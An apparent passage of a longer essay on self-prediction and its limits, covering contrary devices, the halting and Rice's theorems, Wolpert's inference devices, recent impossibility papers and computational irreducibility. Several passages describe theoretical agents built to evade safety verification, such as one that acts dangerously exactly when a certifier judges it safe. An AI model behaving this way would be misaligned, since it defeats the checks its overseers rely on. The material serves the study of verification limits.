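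People don't react to predictions at random, though. Someone who reads that they will brush their teeth tonight will probably brush them. The book's author has trouble only when the reader would respond to a prediction by doing something else, so a reader who doesn't want to prove the book wrong may cause very little trouble. Goldman's book and the contrary device are extreme cases of the same equation, and most people probably fall in between.

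### How a prediction interferes with its event

Ismael asks what would happen if a contrary device met a "natural oracle", a system inside the universe that can predict everything in its future from knowledge of the past. She argues separately that no such oracle exists, because nothing inside the universe can know the universe's total state. But she also explains why even a predictor with all the relevant facts could not give a correct prediction.

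To predict which light will come on, the oracle must first predict what someone will enter into the box. That person will enter the oracle's own prediction, so the oracle must predict what it will predict. Doing so gives it a new fact to take into account, and this fact changes the answer. The past affects the light only through the prediction, so once the prediction is in the box, it determines the light regardless of any other facts about the past.

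Ismael calls this interference. The same thing happens to programmers who write a contrary program and try to predict what it will do by simulating it. To run the simulation, they need the program's input, but that input is supposed to be the simulation's result.

She also gives a version with no box and no delay, in which someone asks the oracle, "Is the answer that is about to appear on your screen 'no'?" If the screen shows "no", the answer is false because "no" did appear, and if it shows "yes", the answer is false because "no" didn't. If the question asks about "yes" instead, either answer will be true. As with the obedient device, interference then guarantees that the prediction is correct.

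Interference is common in public life. Published election forecasts affect who comes out to vote, and stock traders act on each other's predictions.

Ismael compares the paradox with puzzles about time travel. The philosopher John Earman imagined a rocket that can fire a probe into its own past. It fires the probe unless a safety switch is on, and the switch turns on if a sensor detects the probe's return. If everything works, the rocket fires the probe exactly when it doesn't fire it. A consistent history must therefore include a failure, such as a broken sensor. Ismael thinks a world with both oracles and contrary devices would need similar breakdowns, arranged from the beginning of time. Since ordinary deterministic laws don't require such arrangements, she concludes that there are no oracles.

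Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, reply that resolving the paradox doesn't require giving up the possibility of an oracle. Dorst (2022), in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, states that three things can't all happen together: an all-knowing predictor makes a prediction about the device, the device receives it, and the device works properly. Any two of them are compatible.

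Dorst agrees that the combination is logically impossible but still wants to know why. He rejects one popular explanation, that no one can measure the initial state precisely enough. A builder could make the device tolerant of small errors, for example by having the green light come on whenever a lever is within a certain range. A predictor with imperfect measurements would then know enough about the device but would still fail.

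His own explanation is that laws of nature are just patterns in everything that ever happens, including in the future, so a predictor that has yet to face a contrary device can't yet know the laws. Even if this view is right in physics, it can't explain why someone fails to predict the two-line program, because the program's rules are written on the page. Missing facts about the world can't be the reason either, because even an agent in a closed simulation, with a complete file of its future inputs, can't correctly predict a contrary device that is told the prediction. Interference explains the failure in all these cases.

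### The view that prediction has nothing to do with it

Syrakos argues that the paradox has no consequences for determinism or predictability. His main example is a row of five dominoes, each of which knocks over the next. A heavy block can go in either of two slots beyond the last domino. The block props up the last domino if it is in the near slot and leaves room for the domino to fall if it is in the far slot. Anyone who knows where the block is can predict the outcome.

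Suppose a predictor must say what the last domino will do by moving the block. The near slot means "it will fall" and the far slot means "it will stand". Under this rule, every prediction is wrong. Syrakos points out that the same task can be described without the word "prediction". The predictor must either put the block in the near slot and have the last domino fall, or put it in the far slot and have the domino stand. The ordinary laws of physics rule out both combinations, but nobody would call the dominoes unpredictable for that reason.

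According to Syrakos, the right convention can turn anything, even a door knob, into a contrary device, so such devices aren't a special kind of object. The dominoes are an example, because swapping the meanings of the two slots, with nothing else changed, makes every prediction correct.

He also considers a computer that is part of the system it predicts. It sits in a sealed room with the dominoes, simulates the whole room including itself, and then moves the block with a mechanical arm to show its prediction. The simulation gets stuck at the moment the arm moves, because the arm's direction depends on the simulation's final result, which the computer doesn't have yet. The computer could guess that the last domino will fall, but then the simulated arm puts the block in the near slot and the domino stands. If it starts again with the guess that the domino will stand, the domino falls, and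 the results keep alternating forever.

In a signed review, Dzhafarov disagrees with Syrakos's main point. He imagines an all-knowing demon that tries to predict whether it will move or stay put exactly one hour from now. The demon knows it can go against any prediction it makes, and ends up in what he calls "predictive paralysis".

Syrakos differs little from Rummens and Cuypers on the facts, and calls their explanation mostly correct. They agree that the laws fix everything and that a forecaster who doesn't interfere can be right, but they disagree about what "predictable" should mean. Syrakos calls a system predictable if someone can work out what it will do when left alone, which the paradox doesn't affect. Rummens and Cuypers think it also matters whether something inside the universe can state the outcome beforehand. Self-prediction depends on what a system can state about itself, so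 the paradox is relevant to it even if Syrakos is right about determinism.

Swapping the labels also works only with a device wired to respond to one particular signal. Ismael mentions a more elaborate machine that could recognise a prediction of its behaviour in any form and act against it. If such a machine understands English, it doesn't matter which button or slot stands for which outcome, because the machine reacts to what the prediction means. Syrakos accepts that people react to meaning in this way and takes it as a sign of free will, but a deterministic program that reads English could also react to meaning.

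### An AI that reads its own forecast

Suppose a programmer gives the umbrella agent a forecast slot in its memory. Before the agent acts, one part of it writes "umbrella" or "no umbrella" in the slot, and another part reads the slot and decides. If the deciding part always does the opposite of the forecast, the agent is a contrary device, and no forecast in the slot can be correct. This is true even if the agent has a copy of its own source code and the exact sensor reading.

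Rummens and Cuypers also describe mechanisms that go against a prediction only under certain conditions, such as when a person learns that someone is using the prediction to manipulate them. They think human psychology may work this way, and call the resulting ability "take-it-or-leave-it control". But they don't treat unpredictability as proof of freedom, since a machine with no inner life can also be unpredictable. They also don't think freedom requires unpredictability. For example, someone who freely helps a neighbour repair a shed is just as free if another person predicted it.

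Suppose the umbrella agent had such a condition, and did the opposite of the forecast of its action when the reading was from 36 to 45, close to its threshold of 40. For other readings, it would ignore the forecast and follow its usual rule. Once it had the reading, it could correctly forecast its action for 91 of the 101 possible values. For the other ten, it could prove that either forecast would be wrong.

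In those ten cases, the paradox rules out only a correct entry in the slot. The agent can still prove that it will leave the umbrella at home if the slot contains "umbrella" and take it if the slot contains "no umbrella". Together, these two statements fully describe its policy for such readings.

The agent can hold a correct forecast outside the slot if that part of its memory doesn't affect the decision. Suppose the deciding part reads only the slot, and follows the usual rule if the slot is empty. With a reading of 43 and an empty slot, the agent will take the umbrella, and it can store this prediction in a separate part of its memory without changing what it does. If the deciding part instead searches the whole memory for forecasts and does the opposite of whatever it finds, any forecast stored there will be wrong. A designer who wants an AI to predict itself reliably therefore has to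 control what its forecasts can influence, as well as make them accurate.

An AI can also do the opposite of what it predicts without having a rule that mentions forecasts. The guard robot only collects points, but if it knows that burglars can read its forecasts, it will do better by going to the gate it didn't predict. The same could happen to an AI that plays poker, trades shares or negotiates, since its opponents benefit from knowing its next move. A forecast that leaks to them may become false as a result.

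The contrary device refutes the claim that every deterministic system with its own source code can correctly state its next action in advance. But it doesn't rule out correct self-prediction by agents that react differently to predictions. The original umbrella agent, for example, ignores forecasts of its own actions. With a reading of 57, it can write "umbrella" in its slot, read the entry back any number of times, and then take the umbrella.

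## Proofs that no predictor is always right

Like Scriven's chooser, a program that contains the predictor's code can work out the prediction about itself and do the opposite, even if the prediction is kept secret. Logicians have used this trick since the 1930s to prove that many kinds of question about programs can't be answered by any general method.

### The halting theorem

Some programs eventually halt, and others run forever. A program that counts up from 1 and stops at 100 halts, but one that stops only at a whole number whose square is 2 runs forever. It can be much harder to tell whether a program halts. Suppose a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured that there is no such number, so the program halts only if he was wrong. A general method for telling which programs halt would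 settle Goldbach's conjecture, along with many other mathematical questions.

Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. To follow the proof, suppose that someone has written a checker called `halts`. It takes the text of any program p and any input x, and it always finishes. It returns True if p would halt on x and False if p would run forever. Then a programmer can also write this:

```
def contrary(p):
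    if halts(p, p):
        while True:
            pass
```

The new program, `contrary`, takes the text of a program p and uses the checker to find out whether p would halt if given its own text as input. A program can take its own text as input, just as a program that counts words can count the words in its own code. `contrary` enters an endless loop if the checker returns True and halts if the checker returns False.

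`contrary` can be run on its own text. If `halts` then returns True, meaning that `contrary` will halt, `contrary` loops forever. If `halts` returns False, meaning that `contrary` will run forever, `contrary` halts at once. The checker is wrong in both cases, so a checker that is always right can't exist.

The proof applies to any checker that always finishes with an answer. A programmer could patch the checker to recognise `contrary` and answer correctly, but the patched checker will be wrong about a new version of `contrary` that calls it, for the same reason as before.

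This is a diagonal argument, a proof that defeats every candidate predictor by building a case that does the opposite of what that predictor returns about it. The name comes from a table with every program down the side and every program's text along the top. Its top left corner might look like this:

| | Text of A | Text of B | Text of C | Text of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | **halts** | loops | halts | halts |
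| Program B | loops | **loops** | halts | loops |
| Program C | halts | halts | **halts** | loops |
| Program D | loops | halts | halts | **loops** |

The diagonal, in bold, shows what each program does with its own text. The row for `contrary` would have the opposite of each diagonal entry: loops, halts, loops, halts. It differs from A's row in the first column, from B's in the second, and so on. So `contrary` is not in the table, although the table contains every program.

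The checker can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. Confirming that a program never halts is harder, because one that is still running after a year might stop tomorrow.

Lewis and Richardson doubted that Scriven's chooser could always finish repeating the predictor's calculation. That objection doesn't apply here, because the checker is a fixed program that always finishes, and `contrary` has no deadline.

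### From halting to choosing

The same proof works when an agent makes a choice instead of looping forever. *Uncomputability and free will* (Nayakar and Srikanth, 2012) considers agents that choose 0 or 1. Suppose an algorithm could always work out which number an agent will choose on a given input. Nayakar and Srikanth build an agent R that takes the text of an agent p, runs the algorithm to find out what p would choose on its own text, and chooses the other number. When R receives its own text, it chooses the number that the algorithm predicts it won't, so the algorithm must be wrong about R or never finish.

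They also try to derive the result directly from the halting theorem, but their argument relies on an agent that can't be built. The agent outputs 0 if some other program halts and 1 if it doesn't, so it would itself be a halting checker, which the theorem rules out. The argument is easy to repair with an agent that runs the other program and then outputs 0. Anyone who could tell whether this agent will ever act could also tell whether the other program halts.

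Nayakar and Srikanth's proof rules out a general predictor of agents, but it doesn't support their conclusion that free will must be an uncomputable process outside physics, which no machine can simulate. Every agent in the proof is an ordinary program. R needs only a few more lines of code than the algorithm it contradicts, and any computer that can run the algorithm can run R too.

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, gives a version for what he calls deciders. A decider receives problem number k and answers yes (1) or no (0), or never decides. Lloyd also numbers the deciders and defines a function f(d, k) whose value is decider d's answer to problem k, or F, for "fail", if d never decides. He shows that f is uncomputable, meaning that no program gives its correct value in every case.

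To see why, suppose some program does compute f. A programmer can use it to build a decider that, on problem k, computes f(k, k) and then answers 0 if the result is 1, and 1 if the result is 0 or F. This decider always reaches a decision, and it has a number in the list, say g. On problem g, its answer should be f(g, g), but it is built to give a different answer. So no program computes f.

A universal decider can also answer questions about other deciders. Given another decider's number as a second input, it simulates that decider on the problem and gives the result. If the second input is its own number, the question is about its own decision. Lloyd defines a function that gives every universal decider's answer about its own decision, or F if there is no answer, and shows that this function is also uncomputable. He concludes that a decider must sometimes fail to answer questions about its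 own future decisions.

A universal decider asked about itself simulates itself, so any answer it gives is correct. But if it would run forever on a problem, the simulation will too, so it never reports that it won't decide.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the halting theorem from endless loops to a much broader class of program properties. A property is behavioural if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input, including whether it outputs anything at all. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

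So no general method can determine whether an agent will ever take an umbrella, whether it will always take one when its sensor reads above 40, or whether it behaves exactly like the version its programmer tested last week.

The recursion theorem, which lets a program use its own text, makes the proof short. Suppose a program C decides some behavioural property that program A has and program B lacks. By the theorem, there is a program h that obtains its own text and runs C on it. If C classifies h as having the property, h behaves like B. Otherwise, h behaves like A. Either way, C is wrong about h.

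*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies this construction to AI safety. Its agent runs a safety predictor on the agent's own description. If the predictor returns "unsafe", the agent runs only a harmless program, and if it returns "safe", the agent runs a dangerous one.

Rice's theorem doesn't cover facts about a program's text or running time. These aren't behavioural properties, because two programs with identical outputs can differ in both. A simple program can check, for example, whether another program contains the word "umbrella", or whether it halts within a thousand steps on the input 57.

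### A limit that doesn't depend on computing power

All these proofs assume the predictor is a computer program. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) finds a similar limit without this assumption. Its "inference devices" can be people, computers or measuring instruments, and they are limited because they are part of the universe they make inferences about.

Let U be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An inference device has a setup X, which includes the question to be answered, and a conclusion Y, which is "yes" or "no". The device is part of the universe, so each history in U determines both X and Y. The device infers a quantity Γ if, for each possible value of Γ, there is a setup such that, in every history containing it, the device correctly answers whether Γ has that value.

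Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives an example with only three histories:

| History | Setup X | Conclusion Y | Quantity Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | 1 |
| b | 2 | no | 1 |
| c | 1 | no | 2 |

With setup 1, the device correctly answers whether Γ is 1, since it concludes "yes" in history a and "no" in history c. Setup 2 occurs only in history b, where "no" is the correct answer to whether Γ is 2. So the device infers Γ. The definition is generous because it counts the device's answer in history b, which the device would have given anyway.

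To infer its own conclusion, the device needs one setup for the question "will your answer be yes?" and another for "will your answer be no?" As with Ismael's oracle and the word on its screen, any answer to the "yes" question is correct and any answer to the "no" question is wrong. Neither setup in the table works for the "no" question, and no setup in any universe could, because the conclusion would have to differ from itself. So every device has something it can't infer.

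Wolpert also turns the "no" question into one about the future. Suppose the device has to answer at 11 a.m., and let V′ be the set of all states that the universe could be in at noon if the device answers "yes". The question is "will the universe be outside V′ at noon?" If the device answers "yes", it is wrong, because the universe will be inside V′. If it answers "no", it is also wrong, because the universe will be outside V′, provided that different pasts never lead to the same state, as in classical mechanics.

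More computing power doesn't remove the limit. An imaginary machine that could look up whether any ordinary program halts would escape the halting theorem for those programs, but it would still be an inference device and so subject to the limit. According to Wolpert, the limit holds even in a finite universe without chaos, and even for devices that can send signals faster than light. It also applies whether or not the device has a description of itself. Laplace couldn't get around it by building a second demon to infer what the first one can't, with an overseer to choose between them, because he and all his demons together count as a single device.

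The theorem is so general partly because it applies to observation and memory as well as prediction, and even to a device that gives its answer after the event. It guarantees only that each device has at least one blind spot, which another device may not share. Wolpert rejects the stronger claim that a prediction can never allow for its own effect on the person who learns it, because control engineers have methods for doing this.

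He also proves a theorem about two devices, Bob and Alice. Someone asks Bob whether Alice will answer "yes", and at the same time asks Alice whether Bob will not answer "yes". Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right, however much they know.

In general, two devices can't both infer each other if they are "distinguishable", meaning that any setup of one can occur with any setup of the other. One may still infer the other. In any group of devices that are all distinguishable from each other, at most one can infer all the rest.

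The impossibility holds only if Bob and Alice are distinguishable, meaning that the referee can ask them different types of question. Suppose instead that the referee always asks both the same type. If the referee asks each whether the other will answer "yes", both are right if they give the same answer. If the referee asks each whether the other will answer "no", both are right if they give different answers. Bob and Alice could then infer each other perfectly.

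### Impossibility claims from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers claim new limits on what AI systems can predict or verify about themselves. Most apply the classical theorems to agents, and their conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions about time, the range of cases and access to the predictor.

*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) includes a theorem, "Autonomy implies undecidability", that for any autonomous agent, as the paper defines it, there is some condition for which no program can always tell whether the agent and its environment will ever reach it. This is the halting theorem with "reaches the condition" in place of "stops". It depends on there being no time limit, since a program could find out whether they will reach the condition within a million steps by simulating those steps.

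Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that an agent can't compute how far ahead it can predict. But for a particular chaotic system, Ganguly's own formula estimates this horizon as

T = (1/λ) log(δ/Cε)

where ε is the error in the initial measurement, δ is the largest acceptable error, λ is the rate at which errors grow, and C is a constant. The impossibility appears only because Ganguly wants one method for arbitrary environments, and wants it to verify accuracy from every starting state without a time limit. The proof is a sketch that relates this task to the halting problem without showing how to turn one into the other. Ganguly doesn't claim a new incompleteness theorem, and the argument doesn't go beyond the classical ones.

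According to *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), an agent with a fixed computing budget can't in general certify that it is generally intelligent. This follows from a definition of generality that covers tasks the agent hasn't seen. The claim resembles Rice's theorem in that it concerns a property of the agent's behaviour as a whole. It doesn't rule out that the agent can predict what it will do on its next task.

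*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that propose changes to themselves, with an automatic gate that accepts or rejects each change. It proves that no gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else. The proof builds a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. This requires that candidates have no time limit and that their behavior can depend on the gate's decision. The paper acknowledges that the result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem.

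Moser and colleagues go further in a second theorem, about a gate with an easier task. The gate may read the code that generates the proposals, and it only has to find one improvement among them if there is one. Rice's theorem doesn't cover this task, but the same kind of self-reference makes it impossible too. They also show that randomness doesn't help. If a gate used coin flips and was wrong at most a third of the time on each case, an ordinary program could try every possible sequence of flips and take the majority answer. That program would be a perfect gate, which the theorems rule out.

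Franco and Gershenson find that an agent's tools can make its behaviour undecidable. In their example, an agent runs a tool on its input and, if the tool finishes, runs a dangerous program. Predicting whether the agent will do anything dangerous then requires predicting whether the tool halts, which is impossible in general, even if the language model controlling the agent always finishes each of its own steps. The result depends on the tool having no time limit. The undecidability is classical, but Franco and Gershenson also analyse agents that have limits.

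In *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026), the predictor is part of a system that controls a quantum computer. The predictor can run into a contradiction because the control system connects its predictions to the routing of the pulses. The paper attributes the impossibility to self-reference, not to quantum randomness. It credits the impossibility result to Wolpert and contributes a new physical setting.

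In *Fixed Points, a Predictor-Impossibility Theorem, and Applications*, Altman (2026) claims to derive from a theorem about predictors that P is not equal to NP, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. The theorem concerns a list of machines, each with its own finite set of strings to accept or reject. If a machine accepts at least one string, a predictor has to identify all the strings that the machine rejects. Altman concludes that no program can do this for every machine in the list.

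But he also assumes that each machine finishes on every string in its set. A program can then run the machine on every string and record which ones the machine rejects, so a predictor does exist. The contradiction comes from another assumption, that the recursion theorem applies to the list. The theorem only applies to lists that include programs that never finish, so the two assumptions can't both be true, and the argument about P and NP fails.

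*Predictor-Impossibility Theorem and Applications* (2026) gives a later version of the theorem, which amounts to saying that no machine accepts exactly the strings it rejects, leaving aside one special string. This is true, but a second machine can accept exactly the strings the first one rejects by running the first and reversing its answers.

### What the theorems leave predictable

The halting theorem shows that for every predictor there is a program that it gets wrong, but there is no program that every predictor gets wrong. Any given program either halts on a given input or runs forever, so either a predictor that always returns "halts" or one that always returns "runs forever" is right about that case. That predictor is right by luck, but for many programs there is also a proof of whether they halt. For example, anyone who reads the umbrella agent's code can see that it compares one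 number with 40 and stops.

A predictor can also avoid mistakes by simulating a program for, say, a million steps and returning "don't know" if nothing has happened by then. Even a contrary program can't make it wrong, because "don't know" gives the program no prediction to contradict. But the predictor will miss some simple truths. Franco and Gershenson describe an agent that runs a particular safety certifier on itself for a little longer at each step. The agent makes a harmless request if the certifier hasn't approved it yet, and does something dangerous if it has. A certifier that never makes mistakes therefore can't approve the agent, so the agent stays harmless forever. People can prove this if they know that the certifier is reliable, even though the certifier can never certify it.

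All the proofs about programs also depend on the programs having unlimited time or memory. A program with B bits of memory in total, and no further input, has at most 2^B possible states. If it returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same cycle forever. So if a program with 20 bits has not halted after 2^20 = 1,048,576 steps, it never will. The halting question is therefore computable for any real computer that stays within a fixed amount of memory.

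The number of steps can still be impractically large. Franco and Gershenson consider agents that remember only their last L results, each a whole number from 0 to B. They show that simulating (B + 3)^L rounds is enough to decide whether such an agent will ever make a dangerous request, provided its tools have a time limit and a program can recognise which requests are dangerous. For an agent that remembers ten results between 0 and 97, that is 10^20 rounds. Reading the agent's code can help in particular cases, but they prove that the general problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory.

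An agent may also be unable to compute something that is computable. Simulating a program with B bits of memory while counting up to 2^B steps takes roughly 2B bits, half for a copy of the program's memory and half for the counter. A larger machine could use this method on the agent, but the agent can't use it on its whole self, because the copy alone would fill its memory.

A time limit works in a similar way. If an agent must act within T steps, a predictor can simulate T steps and report the result. Moser and colleagues explain that the diagonal argument then fails because a contrary program has to run the predictor inside itself, and if the predictor takes more than T steps, the program runs out of time before it can react. The predictor can therefore be right every time, but it is slower than the agent. This is a serious drawback for self-prediction, since the answer may arrive after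 the action.

A time-limited gate also fails to account for what a program does after the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates to a program that solves ten tasks, but none within the limit. Each update brings one task within the limit and breaks another. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve at all has fallen from 10 to 5. The construction uses no self-reference, and the gate correctly predicts what each version will do within the limit.

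### Is a decider that claims to predict itself lying?

Lloyd thinks unpredictability explains why people feel free, and he proposes a test of four questions that a decider can put to itself:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I make my decisions by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model and simulate, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

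A decider that answers yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth is likely to believe that it has free will. Lloyd says that a decider that answers yes to all four is "lying".

That is too strong, even by his own account. He writes that uncomputability makes only some decisions unpredictable, and that there is no general way to find out in advance which ones. His fourth question doesn't ask about all decisions. If a programmer gives the umbrella agent its own source code and the ability to run any other program, it can answer yes to the first three questions. It can also prove what it will do for every sensor reading, so it can truthfully answer yes to the fourth when asked about its umbrella decisions. A yes would be false only if the agent claimed to predict its decision on every possible problem, and even then it might be mistaken rather than lying.

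Lloyd also qualifies his third question. Simulating every other decider requires the ability to add memory without limit, which no real computer or person has. The proof of uncomputability doesn't apply to a decider with fixed memory, and the remaining obstacles are limits on time and memory.

Lloyd's own example of free choice is lunch at a restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then always order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew in advance what he would order, but he didn't. The halting theorem doesn't explain why he didn't know, because anyone who had kept a record of his lunches, including Lloyd himself, could have predicted the next one without simulating his brain.

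Gödel saw no conflict between freedom and foreknowledge. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* (Calude, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) quotes his views from notes by the writer Rudy Rucker. Gödel thought a complete theory of a person's behaviour should be possible, though a "mischievous" person who learned it could act against it. But he held that people who knew themselves completely would know exactly what they were going to do, because "one does not deliberately do the opposite of what one wants". The diagonal proofs don't refute this claim, since they depend on programs built to act against predictions. They do rule out a general method of self-prediction that works for those programs too.

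## How much computing a prediction takes

For an agent with a deadline, the obstacle to self-prediction is no longer the halting theorem but the time that the prediction takes.

### Deciders with a deadline

Lloyd also considers deciders that must answer yes or no within T steps, where T depends on the lengths of the decider's description and the problem. He counts a decider that hasn't answered by then as answering no, so every decider has an answer to every problem. A program can find that answer by simulating the decider for T steps. Lloyd asks whether a program could always find it while taking no more than T steps of its own.

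His proof adapts a diagonal argument that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. Suppose a program f can work out any decider's answer to any problem within that decider's deadline. As in Lloyd's proof for deciders without a deadline, a programmer can use f to build a decider, g, that gives the opposite of decider k's answer to problem k. Reversing the answer adds only a few steps, which don't count in this theory, so g meets its deadline. But then f is wrong about g's answer to the problem with g's own number, so any program that is right about every decider must sometimes take more than T steps.

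A slower predictor avoids the contradiction, because g runs out of time before it can react. According to Lloyd, Hartmanis and Stearns showed that about T² steps are enough, which is a trillion steps for a deadline of a million. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) cites a better result, that simulating a program multiplies its running time only by a factor that grows logarithmically, so the predictor doesn't have to be much slower. For a million steps, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, but the full factor also includes a constant that depends on the machine.

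Lloyd's theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that a predictor that is right about every decider must be slow in some cases, but doesn't show how common those cases are. If a decider counts to a million and then answers yes, anyone who reads its code can predict the answer at once. Lloyd sometimes makes a stronger claim, that predicting people's decisions takes at least as much effort "on average" as making them. His proof doesn't support that claim, because a predictor could be fast for nearly every decider that anyone has built and slow only for a few strange ones.

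Lloyd's theorem is also unconditional, unlike many results about computing time. Some of those results assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as exp(n/√log n). Results that relied on the hypothesis lost their support, but Lloyd's theorem still stands because its proof constructs a hard case without assuming that any known problem is hard.

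### An agent that simulates itself

Suppose an agent can compute for one million steps before it must act. It tries to predict its action by simulating its entire run, including the part in which it makes the prediction. Simulating one step takes ten real steps.

With its million steps, the agent can simulate only the first 100,000 steps of its run. In those steps, the simulated agent simulates 10,000 steps of another copy of itself. The copies nested inside that one get through 1,000 steps, then 100, 10 and 1. When the million steps run out, all of these agents are still simulating, so none has reached the code that makes the decision.

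A larger budget doesn't help. Ten times as many steps would only add one more level of nesting. To see why no budget is enough, let S be the total number of steps in the run, a the steps spent on everything except the simulation, and c the cost of each simulated step. Then

S = a + cS

If c is 1 or more, no finite number of steps satisfies this equation. If c is ½, for example, S is 2a and the agent can finish. The agent can therefore predict its whole run only if its method takes less work than the run itself.

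The agent's action may still be easy to predict. If running out of time counts as a no, the agent will answer no, and anyone who understands the regress can predict this without simulating anything. The agent could work this out too if it reasoned about its code instead of running it.

The regress also disappears if the agent simulates only its decision-making code, and that code ignores the prediction. Suppose the decision takes 50,000 steps and simulating it takes 500,000. The agent then has a correct prediction halfway through its budget and makes the decision by step 550,000. Without the prediction, it would have finished by step 50,000. For step-by-step simulation, Lloyd is right that "It is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself." An agent that finds a shortcut in its own code can predict its decision in fewer steps.

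### Processes without shortcuts

Some processes can be predicted with a shortcut. Pioneer Works' *Picture This* gives the example of an idealised planet orbiting an idealised star, where a formula predicts the outcome of a million orbits without following any of them. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued in the 1980s that many other processes have no such formula. Predicting one of these takes about as much computing as running it, a property he named computational irreducibility.

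His best-known examples are cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change according to a fixed rule. The colour of each new cell depends on the three nearest cells in the row above. Here are the first five rows of two automata that start from a single black cell, with 1 for black and 0 for white:

```
 Rule 158        Rule 30

     1              1
    111            111
   11101          11001
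  1110011        1101111
 111011101      110010001
```

Under Rule 30, a new cell is black if exactly one of the three cells above it is black, or if the middle and right ones are black and the left one is white. Rule 158 is the same except that a new cell is also black if all three cells above it are black.

Zwirn and Delahaye point out that Rule 158 has a simple pattern. If the top row is row 0, every even row after it consists of one or more copies of 1110, followed by a 1. Row 1,000 has 500 copies. Someone who knows the pattern can write down that row's 2,001 cells directly, whereas working through the rows in order means calculating 1,002,000 cells. Rule 30 differs from Rule 158 in only one case out of eight, but Zwirn and Delahaye could see no comparable pattern in it.

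In 2019 Wolfram offered prizes for answers to three questions about the column of cells under the first black cell of the cellular automaton Rule 30. His *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* reports that the column doesn't start repeating in its first billion steps. One question, as listed in Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram announces 30000 in prizes in rule 30 contest*, is whether finding the nth cell of the column always takes work that grows at least in proportion to n. Even if it does, there could still be a much faster method than running the automaton, which takes work that grows as n².

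Computational irreducibility is hard to define exactly. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) points out that a method could take as long as calculating all the earlier states without passing through them, so ruling out faster methods doesn't rule out different ones. But requiring a method to pass through exactly the same states would be too strict, since a program could go through them in a slightly different notation.

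Zwirn and Delahaye's definition allows for such differences. It applies to a function f on the whole numbers, such as one where f(n) encodes row n of an automaton. T(n) is the time the fastest possible machine takes to produce f(1) through f(n) in order. The function is computationally irreducible if every machine that computes it has to produce, in the same order, data from which one fixed program can quickly recover each of the values f(1) through f(n). "Quickly" means in much less than T(n)/n steps, the average time per value.

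They prove that if f is irreducible, no machine can compute it faster than by going through all the values in order, apart from a constant factor. Suppose a machine M computes f(n). A modified machine can run M and pause it each time it produces the data for one of the values, to recover that value and write it down. The n pauses together take much less than T(n) steps, so the modified machine takes about as long as M. But it produces all the values in order, so it can't be faster than T(n), and neither can M. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* also states that irreducible processes can't be predicted much faster than by simulation, but this is true by its definition of irreducibility.

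Zwirn and Delahaye didn't prove that any particular function is irreducible, and Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, says whether any exist is an open problem. Their candidates include Rule 30, the nth prime number and 2^n written in decimal. But 2^n can't be irreducible, because for large n, repeated squaring with a fast multiplication method takes far less time than going through all the powers. Starting from 2, nine squarings and five doublings give 2^1000, which has 302 digits, while writing out every power of 2 on the way takes about 150,000 digits.

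People have also found shortcuts in computations that seemed to have none. Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge built an AI system that found and proved new rules for 11 small Turing machines, each covering many steps at once, according to iXBT's *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026). Nobody knows whether any of the 11 machines ever halts, so even a proven shortcut may not answer the question someone cares about.

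Zwirn and Delahaye show that nobody can greatly speed up a universal machine, meaning one that can run any program from its text. If someone could, every program would run faster on it, including programs for problems that provably can't be solved any faster. Their result follows from the time hierarchy theorem, a refined version of a theorem by Hartmanis and Stearns. It leaves open whether the output of a particular program, such as an AI's decision procedure, can be computed faster than by running the program.

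Irreducibility also implies little about a single prediction. Zwirn and Delahaye note that the fastest program for any one case just prints the answer. A one-line program that prints "umbrella" correctly predicts the umbrella agent on many days, and would do so even if the agent's code were irreducible, but it is hard to know which days those are.

### Does a predictor have to repeat the agent's steps?

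*Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021) focuses less on how long a prediction takes than on how the predictor arrives at it. In its thought experiment, a cook named John Smith chooses his breakfast from thousands of dishes. On some mornings he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. One evening, researchers scan his apartment in perfect detail, including his brain and body. They lock the scan in a safe with a powerful computer, which uses it to simulate the night and the following morning.

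The simulation uses only information from the previous evening to work out that John will choose an omelette, whether it finishes early or late. If it finishes early, the researchers have the answer before he has thought about breakfast, and if it finishes late, they can invite him to watch them open the safe afterwards. Krumm and Müller argue that the finishing time makes no difference to John's free will, but they think it matters whether something in the simulation corresponds to his memory of his wife.

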